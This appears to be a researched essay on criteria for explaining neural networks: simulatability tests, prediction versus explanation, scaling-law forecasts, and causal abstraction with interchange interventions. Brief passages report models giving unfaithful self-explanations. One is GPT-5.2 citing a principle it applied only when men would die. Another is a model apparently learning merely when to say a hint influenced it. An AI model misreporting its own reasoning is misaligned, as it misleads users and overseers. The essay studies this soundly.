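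But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, so that driving straight would kill the women, it swerved.

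People seem to gain much less than the AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. The study is small, but an explanation that makes people much more confident and barely more accurate could do harm.

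### Replacing the person with an AI

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so most recent experiments use a language model as the simulator. This also makes it possible to test descriptions of a network's parts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responds to. A simulator then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each point in a text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored. In the XOR network, the description "active when both inputs are 1" would get a perfect score for h₂ on the four inputs.

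Bills and colleagues published a description and a score for every neuron in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, though stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models. A low score does not show whether the description is bad, the simulator is weak, or the neuron does nothing a short phrase could capture.

An unrestricted AI simulator would make the criterion trivial. A computer that receives a network's weights can run them and reproduce every output, so a printout of the weights would be a perfect explanation. Requiring a person to do the simulating rules out the printout. Chen and colleagues note that raw weights are perfectly faithful but hardly simulatable, because people cannot interpret them easily.

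Even if the simulator receives only words, it can succeed without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a simulator given only the task and the class names scored above 70%. It apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and adding explanations changed its predictions little.

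One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn from the explanations what each label means. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations for revealing what the labels stand for, even if they reveal nothing about how the classifier works. The best-scoring explanation only named the class the classifier had chosen.

The result also depends on which AI does the simulating. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations improved a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, a stronger one's by about 15, and people's by 2. The AI results are not directly comparable with the human ones, because the AI judges covered more models and questions and could decline to infer an answer. But on the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, when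 chance agreement would be 50%. On a task that asked for logical inference from the explanation, Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

An AI simulator is therefore a reasonable substitute when somebody has checked that it predicts the way the intended audience does on the same task. Without such a check, the score measures how much that AI can extract from an explanation, which may be all that a developer needs. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to explain themselves consistently, counts an explanation as useful if a user or a piece of code can predict the model with it. Its example is a model that refuses exactly those requests that contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it would be a very good explanation that either a person or a program could apply.

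### Right predictions from wrong causes

A description can pass a simulation test and still misstate what happens inside the network. For example, "OR minus AND" misstates how the XOR network computes its output, but a test that compares only outputs on the four inputs could not detect the mistake.

The neuron descriptions show the same gap in a real network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions from Bills and colleagues' dataset in two ways. The first checked whether a neuron is active for all and only the text that fits its description. The second used interventions, which deliberately change the neuron's value, to check whether the network uses the neuron to represent the concept described. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

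Mayne and colleagues' data suggest that self-explanations also help mostly for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes gave an NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the originals. So a model with no access to the one it was explaining could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. They emphasise the remaining tenth, which they attribute to self-knowledge.

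Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. Their task differs too much from the earlier one to refute that result, but any self-knowledge seems to be a small part of what makes explanations useful.

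Better tests can at least establish which features of the input matter. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompt to locate its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared once in 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, and a person can use it to predict what other names would do. For example, "upper" and "lower" also produced many errors. But the experiment doesn't show how the names had this effect inside the network, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly limit their explanations to behaviour.

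They also gave a strong language model three tools for reading a network's activations and asked it to predict the results of such edits. None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone did. Both the edited feature and the behaviour usually appeared in the outputs, but a causal link between them almost never did.

Training models to score well on simulation tests does not reliably close the gap. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when its written reasoning let a simulator predict its answers to altered questions. This improved the simulator's score by 35 points on questions with a planted hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", but improved accuracy by 2 points on ordinary related questions, and it did not help with hints against an answer. One step of the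 training rewrote the reasoning to state that the hint had influenced the answer, so the model may mainly have learned when to say this. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write longer explanations of their own behaviour, and found that these helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

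## Explanatory as predictive

A simulation test requires a person or an AI to use the explanation to make the prediction. If we drop this requirement, a model is highly explanatory whenever its forecasts are correct, even if no one can follow the steps that produce them. This criterion is easy to score, and networks would do very well on it as models of the world.

### Explanation as deduction from laws

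In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts:

laws L₁, …, Lₘ and facts C₁, …, Cₖ ⟹ explanandum E

The premises must be true, and the deduction must depend on at least one of the laws. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow must be 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This deduction explains the length of the shadow.

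Someone could have made the same deduction the night before, as a forecast. Hempel concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in whether we already know that E is true. This symmetry thesis claims both that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel later defended the first claim and left the second open. The second matters more for networks because it comes close to the claim that whatever predicts accurately also explains.

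The flagpole is the best-known counterexample to the symmetry thesis. As Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) recount in *From Observation to Insight*, we can also deduce the height of the pole from its shadow. A person who measures a shadow of 17.3 metres can correctly predict that the pole will measure 10 metres, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. The deduction meets every condition that Hempel and Oppenheim set for an explanation, so it also counts against their account.

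A falling barometer similarly predicts a storm without explaining it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel could reply that "a storm follows whenever the barometer falls" is not a law, since it fails for a broken barometer. This reply doesn't work for the flagpole, because the laws of optics are genuine laws.

Both examples are predictions that do not explain, so they don't count against the first half of the thesis. The usual objection to that half comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. We explain a patient's paresis by the earlier syphilis, although nobody could have predicted the paresis from it. Hempel answered that this is only a partial explanation, because it leaves out why this patient developed paresis and others with syphilis did not. His answer seems right,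 and it fits a notion like "highly explanatory", which comes in degrees.

Defenders of prediction can still make the weaker claim that we cannot check an explanation that predicts nothing. We can check the syphilis explanation because it predicts that a patient with paresis will turn out to have had syphilis, even though it doesn't predict who will get paresis. So an explanation can be testable without predicting what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include testable predictions among their conditions for explaining a network, and few people on either side of the debate would drop that condition, but they disagree about whether prediction is enough.

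### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This gave excellent forecasts but no reason for the shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and a law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

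They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

They then trained the network a little further on new tasks, to see how it generalised from a small amount of data. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them like Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance.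 When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the program found the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks they trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal. But when the networks were trained further to output the whole board, the boards they produced were often wrong, and these wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have retained about as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

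A defender of the predictive view can reply that these are also tests of prediction, since the orbit network fails when it has to predict forces. Perhaps a model is highly explanatory if it predicts correctly across many kinds of question, in which case Newton's theory is more explanatory than Kepler's. This is a better criterion, but somebody has to choose the questions. The orbit network is nearly perfect if only positions count and bad if forces count too, and a criterion based on prediction alone gives us no way to choose which to include.

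The tests also give only indirect evidence about how the network predicts orbits, because they show how it learns a new task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the network that Vafa's team had released. Its inputs were positions rounded to a grid, and each grid value had its own internal code, which started out random. After training, the codes gave the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, so the network lacked the accurate map of space it would need to compute distances and forces.

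Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the network could use, and checked which quantities they could read from its activations with a linear formula.

| Past positions visible | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
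| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would. Given only two positions, it seems to compute forces, as Newton would. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because its method is less sensitive to noise. Ranking the two by how accurately they predict orbits would therefore make the curve-fitter count as more explanatory than the network that represents the force. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works.

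The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that is given only two positions has to compute the last term, which contains the acceleration. Acceleration is proportional to force, so the network can hardly predict well without something equivalent to the force. The experiment also does not show that the network uses the quantity the researchers read from its activations, which would require an intervention.

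Rounding may be another reason why the original network could predict so well without representing gravity. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps, each about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the sun. In half of their data, observations were a week apart. Over a week, the formula's last term for the Earth is about the size of one step, so rounding hides much of the effect of gravity between one observation and the next.

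A similar gap appears in biology. Posner and colleagues describe networks trained on gene activity in single cells. The networks' internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Disturbing a gene can break these correlations, and the networks predicted the effects no better than simple baselines did.

### Predicting neurons

The longest-running version of this dispute is about the ventral visual system. To predict a visual neuron's response, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, and fit a linear formula

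predicted firing rate = c + v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ

where a₁, …, aₙ are activations in the network and the constants c, v₁, …, vₙ come from the neuron's responses to some of the images. They test the formula on images that they did not use to fit it. Both sides can accept that these predictions are good.

Cao and Yamins hold that some of these networks explain the visual system. They regard them as "runnable abstractions", which leave out most biological detail but can still process an image from start to finish. They see the fit between network and brain as an abstract equivalence between the network's operations and the brain's activities. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2022) reply that the networks and the visual system do not match closely enough. One of their main examples concerns texture. If an image combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people usually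 see a cat, but many image-recognition networks classify it as an elephant. Such a network may predict neurons' responses well and still fail to match how people categorise objects.

Colaço and colleagues offer five guidelines for this debate, which ask researchers to:

1. define "explanation";
2. specify which fact about the visual system they want to explain;
3. specify which features of the network do the explaining;
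4. ask how much explanatory information the network contains, since no model is complete;
5. state how much of it must be intelligible, and to whom.

The first guideline accounts for much of the disagreement here. Someone who requires an accurate description of causes will side with Bowers, while those who accept a rough model that improves understanding will side with Cao and Yamins. The texture example falls under the second guideline. It is a serious objection to a network as an explanation of how people categorise objects, but not necessarily as an explanation of, say, the responses of individual neurons.

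The third guideline leads to the most useful tests, because researchers can check a specific claim about which parts correspond. Colaço and colleagues cite an experiment by Sexton and Love (2022) on the proposed match between layers and brain regions. Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity onto a network's activations and checked whether the network could still categorise images. It could do so only when they mapped the activity to a high layer, even if the activity came from an early region of the brain. This result counts against the proposed match, however well the network predicts individual neurons. The linear formula can combine activations from any layer, so a good fit is weak evidence that the parts correspond.

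Colaço and colleagues offer five guidelines that replace the vague question of whether networks explain vision with several that can be answered. The guidelines do not settle the original question and are not meant to. Under all five, predictive accuracy is not sufficient for explanation.

Some philosophers fear that better prediction makes explanation harder. Mazviita Chirimuuta compares two methods of estimating arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. The older one, from 1986, gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds these directions up, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires. It misrepresents the brain in some ways but is easy to understand. The newer one, an artificial neural network from 2012, predicts better but is opaque. Chirimuuta argues that writing out the network's equations by hand would not make it much easier to understand, because they are non-linear and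 have many more terms than the older method's.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that the more accurate model may be harder to understand, but deny that neuroscientists must therefore understand the brain less well. Neuroscientists use the model only as a means to understand the brain. With enough analysis, a complicated model could help them make rough predictions about the brain without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and work out how to intervene on it. They can also combine what they learn from the model with evidence from other methods.

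This seems correct. Newton's law is a clear counterexample to any general trade-off between prediction and explanation, since it predicts more than Kepler's ellipses and also explains them. But Crook and Kästner make their claim on the condition that interpreting the model is feasible, which is in doubt for large networks. Emily Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is instead weak evidence linking the model to the phenomenon. On any of these views, a predictive model can be a good source of explanations without itself being an explanation.

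### Forecasting a network's loss

Prediction can also be a test of how well we understand the networks themselves. The best-known forecasts of this kind concern the loss of language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that receives "I really like" and assigns some probability to "chocolate", the actual next word. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position i, the loss over n tokens is

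L = −(1/n)(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)

This is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. At 0.76 it gets 47%.

A scaling law relates the loss to the resources used in training. In a simple version,

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

where C is the number of calculations used in training, L∞ is the lowest loss that more calculation could reach, and a and b are positive constants. Engineers train a series of small networks, fit the three constants to their losses, and use the formula to forecast the loss of a much larger network before they pay for it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

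Such a forecast looks like one of Hempel's deductions, with the formula as the law and the amount of calculation as the particular fact. But an engineer can make it without knowing anything about what the network will learn or why b has its value. Theorists have proposed reasons why loss should follow such a curve, but the forecast does not use them. Without those reasons, it is hard to tell whether the formula is a law or a summary of past training runs that might stop holding under new conditions.

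The loss is also a narrow thing to explain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The loss also doesn't determine what the finished product can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers.

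### When the trend broke

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that show how a trend that looks successful can fail. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of training.

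METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to these data. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The difference is large in practice. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Extending the earlier trend from GPT-4 gives 0.76 in about 2030, but OpenAI reached it in 2026.

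This does not refute the scaling law. The trend that broke relates loss to time, whereas the scaling law relates loss to the number of calculations used in training, and OpenAI may have started to use far more calculations. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training calculations on the horizontal axis, which would help to show whether this explains the break. Under the scaling law, if the number of calculations, C, grows by the same factor every year, the gap between L and L∞ shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that C did not grow steadily, the law changed, or both.

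The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The figures also may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. The loss is an average per token, so the same text can give a different loss if the model splits it differently. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, but the published figures don't rule it out.

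A change in OpenAI's research may be enough to explain the break. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. In support, gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from around March 2026 was the result of two years of research. The break in METR's chart comes at almost the same point, which fits this account. But gw proposed it after seeing the break, and presents it as the default hypothesis, not as an established fact.

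If the account is right, an explanation would have added a condition to the forecast. The straight line gave a slope of 0.022 a year but didn't show what kept it there. Someone who knew that the slope was low because pretraining had stalled would have expected it to stay low only as long as the stall lasted. They still could not have predicted the month when the slope would change without knowing OpenAI's plans, but they would have known to watch for the end of the stall.

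Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, show how researchers can begin to find such conditions. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, and trained small models on different combinations of the two, so that they could change one while keeping the other fixed. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it about 3.7 times as efficient. Unlike a trend line through the same years, which would show only the total, this breakdown implies that progress would slow sharply if data stopped improving, even if model design kept improving at the same rate. The experiments were small and used public data, so the proportions may be different at a company like OpenAI.

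None of this explains how any particular network works. We could know exactly how much of the drop in loss came from data, model design and extra computation, and still not know how a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 does mathematics. Capability indices do not show the break that appears in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesize that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

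The two explanations of the break fit the 2026 data about equally well, so only measurements of later models can help decide between them. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. By contrast, Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training methods could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. In that case, the loss could keep falling as steeply or fall faster.

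## Explanatory as naming the causal mechanism

We can predict a flagpole's height from its shadow, but we cannot change the height by changing the shadow. Shortening the pole would shorten the shadow, whereas tilting the ground to lengthen the shadow would not change the pole's height. In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward based a general account of explanation on this difference between predicting an outcome and changing it. On his account, we explain an outcome by identifying its causes, which are the factors that would change it if we intervened on them. A model is therefore more explanatory if we can use it to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

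*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies this account to neural networks. Networks suit it unusually well because researchers can set any activation to any value, run the rest of the network and repeat the experiment exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. For example, the XOR network outputs 0 for the input (1, 1). If we hold h₂ at 0 instead of 1, the output rises to 2, so the output depends on h₂.

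But finding things that make a difference is not enough. We could answer every question about what makes a difference from a printout of the network's weights, so the printout would again count as a perfect explanation. The transistors that Donkey Kong needed to run also made a difference, but identifying them explained almost nothing about how the chip works.

Another group of philosophers, the mechanists, also want to know the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen describe this as explaining why by explaining how. The engineers' account of the chip is a good mechanistic explanation because it divides the chip into the right parts. Nobody designed the parts of a trained network, so researchers have to find them.

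### Conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these ideas in four conditions for mechanistic interpretability. The computational trace meets all four, but many familiar kinds of explanation do not.

| Condition | Requirement | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It is about the network, not the larger system that contains it | A chatbot gave this answer because of the reasoning it wrote out first |
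| Ontic | It refers only to real entities | The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives an unbroken chain from cause to effect | The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated |
| Falsifiable | Some possible result would show it to be wrong | The network uses whatever features it needs |

The rod example fails because it cites a law and leaves out the mechanism. We could repair it by adding that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them and lengthens the rod. The causal-mechanistic condition also excludes explanations by correlation and explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".

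The ontic condition is the hardest to check in a network, because nobody can see directly whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether some activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. In the XOR network, h₂ passes all three as a representation of "both inputs are 1". It is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, and the output depends on it. It can also misrepresent the inputs, since forcing it to 1 on the input (0, 1) makes the network output 0, as it would if both inputs were 1.

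A description can meet all four conditions and still be wrong about a particular network, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define explanatory faithfulness. A description has it, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer match the network's activations there. "OR minus AND" has only behavioural faithfulness to the XOR network, because it gives an intermediate value of 1 where h₁ is 2.

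However, "closely match" depends on how we translate between the description and the activations. Suppose we count OR as true whenever h₁ is positive, AND as true whenever h₂ is positive, and the output as 1 whenever it is positive. The description "OR and not AND" then fits the network perfectly. It even gives the right answer if we take h₁ from one of the four inputs and h₂ from another. A precise definition of faithfulness therefore has to include the translation.

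### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction is a definition of this kind. It relates a network L to a simpler algorithm H, which consists of variables and rules for computing each variable from others. A map τ translates the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

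τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that the map covers. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Suppose that a network adds three digits x, y and z, and we think it does so in two steps:

s = x + y,  output = s + z

The network has two hidden units:

a = ReLU(x + y + 2z),  b = ReLU(x + y),  output = (a + b)/2

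ReLU changes nothing here because the digits are never negative, and the output is always the correct sum. Since b always equals x + y, we might guess that b is where the network stores s. We can test this by swapping a value from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). This gives a = 9, b = 3 and an output of 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 7). This gives a = 23 and b = 9.
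3. Run it on the base input again, but set b to 9. The output is (9 + 9)/2 = 9.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, by setting s to 9 and keeping z = 3. The output is 12.

The outputs do not match because a also depends on x + y, and the swap left a unchanged. So b alone does not play the role of s, even though b is perfectly correlated with x + y.

A better map uses both units. Let s = b and r = (a − b)/2, so that r always equals z. To change s from 3 to 9, we keep r = 3 and convert back to a and b, which gives b = 9 and a = s + 2r = 15. The network then outputs (15 + 9)/2 = 12, as the algorithm does.

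Researchers score a map by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tried

The map that uses both units scores 100%. The map that uses b alone is right only when the base and source inputs happen to have the same value of x + y, which occurs 6.7% of the time for random digits. The score therefore distinguishes a value that the network merely contains from one that it uses in the way the algorithm requires. Researchers who read the force of gravity from the activations of an orbit-predicting network did not make this check.

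Nobody knows the map in a trained network in advance. The usual method, distributed alignment search, starts from a proposed algorithm and trains a map until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers then compute the score on swaps they did not use for training.

Geiger and colleagues describe a successful case. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Some psychologists argued that networks could not generalise correctly on such tasks, but a network learned this one. Distributed alignment search showed that an obvious algorithm fitted the network. The algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. No set of individual neurons matched the algorithm's variables, so the researchers first had to rotate the space of activations to make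 each variable correspond to a combination of neurons.

### How many explanations pass

A perfect score would settle how the network works if only one algorithm could get it. We can already see a problem by adding a third hidden unit to the adding network, c = ReLU(x), and giving it an output weight of 0. The new unit has no effect on any output. But we can now recover all three digits from the hidden layer with linear formulas:

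x = c,  y = b − c,  z = (a − b)/2

A rival algorithm computes t = y + z first and then adds x. To swap in the value of t from the source input (4, 5, 7), we replace the recovered y and z with 5 and 7 and convert back, which gives a = 20, b = 6 and c = 1. The network outputs 13, and so does the rival algorithm, since 1 + 12 = 13. This works for every swap, so the rival scores 100%. The original algorithm still scores 100%, so the score supports both "the network adds x and y first" and "the network adds y and z first". The second claim depends on a unit that we could delete without changing any output.

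In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such rivals. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which kept it small enough that they could list its possible explanations. They counted two explanations as incompatible if both were meant to explain the same behaviour using the same method of simplification, but named different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

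They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map each onto the network. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 perfect maps in total. They also started with parts of the network and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 readings.

The larger number is less worrying than it looks because a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right outputs when run alone, which tests behavioural faithfulness. If several circuits in a network can each produce those outputs, they may simply be redundant. The 159 maps are stronger evidence because they passed the swapping test, although many of them place the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses could ignore those differences, but would find it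 harder to dismiss the fact that two different algorithms both passed.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on single logic gates and varied the number of units in each hidden layer from 2 to 5. The median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training on several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. This suggests that rival explanations are more common when a network has more capacity than its task needs.

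Listing every explanation of a large network is impossible. The closest Méloux and colleagues came was with a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that gave the same results as those layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### When the map can be anything

The maps in the adding example were linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the criterion then becomes trivial. Any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

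- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

With only two hidden units, the adding network has the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so no map can make it match an algorithm that treats x and y differently. The third unit removes this obstacle, even though the network never uses it. If a layer preserves all the information in the input, a map can make it fit the first step of any algorithm by computing that step itself.

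Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier, arguing that if any mapping between physical states and computational states counts as an implementation, then nearly every object implements nearly every computation. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also reproduce the causal relations between the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem strengthens the old argument, because it holds even with this causal requirement.

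Sutter and colleagues tested whether the maps that the theorem proves exist can be found in practice. They trained networks on the task with two pairs of objects and compared linear maps with much more flexible ones, which were reversible neural networks. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer badly, which would suggest that the network has combined the two comparisons by the third layer. With flexible maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the difference between layers that supported this interpretation disappeared. The flexible maps even scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

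Sutter and colleagues found the same with language models from the Pythia series, which had 31 million to 410 million weights. After a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. Flexible maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size, although none of these models could do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the network solves the task. But each swap passes the activations through the map and back, so a flexible map can supply the computation that the network lacks.

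One partial exception was an algorithm that merely copies the first object before doing anything else, which scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the flexible maps being too small, not to the network. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the algorithm is right, because a failed search can lower it and a flexible map can raise it.

### Networks that multiply permutations

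Researchers have also reached rival explanations without looking for them. The best-documented case concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians understand permutations very well.

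*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) concluded that the networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu et al., 2023) recreated the same set-up and concluded instead that neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are classes of equal size. For example, all the permutations that put item 1 in position 5 form one coset.

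Some of the neurons fit both accounts. Every permutation is either even or odd, according to how many swaps of two items it takes to produce it. Let e be +1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. Stander and colleagues found neurons for this property in every network they trained. Two of them can work together as follows:

ReLU(e₁ − e₂) + ReLU(e₂ − e₁)

This is 0 if the combined permutation is even and 2 if it is odd. The even and odd permutations are two cosets, so this is a coset calculation. But +1 and −1 are also 1×1 matrices, and multiplying the values for two permutations gives the value for their combination, so they form a representation.

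Other neurons are more complicated. According to Stander and colleagues, each of them helps to rule out one item from one position. Five items and five positions give 25 such facts, which together identify the permutation. They supported this account with interventions, and reported that they needed extensive effort to understand why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones. They concluded that even in such a simple setting, it is extremely hard to be confident about an interpretation.

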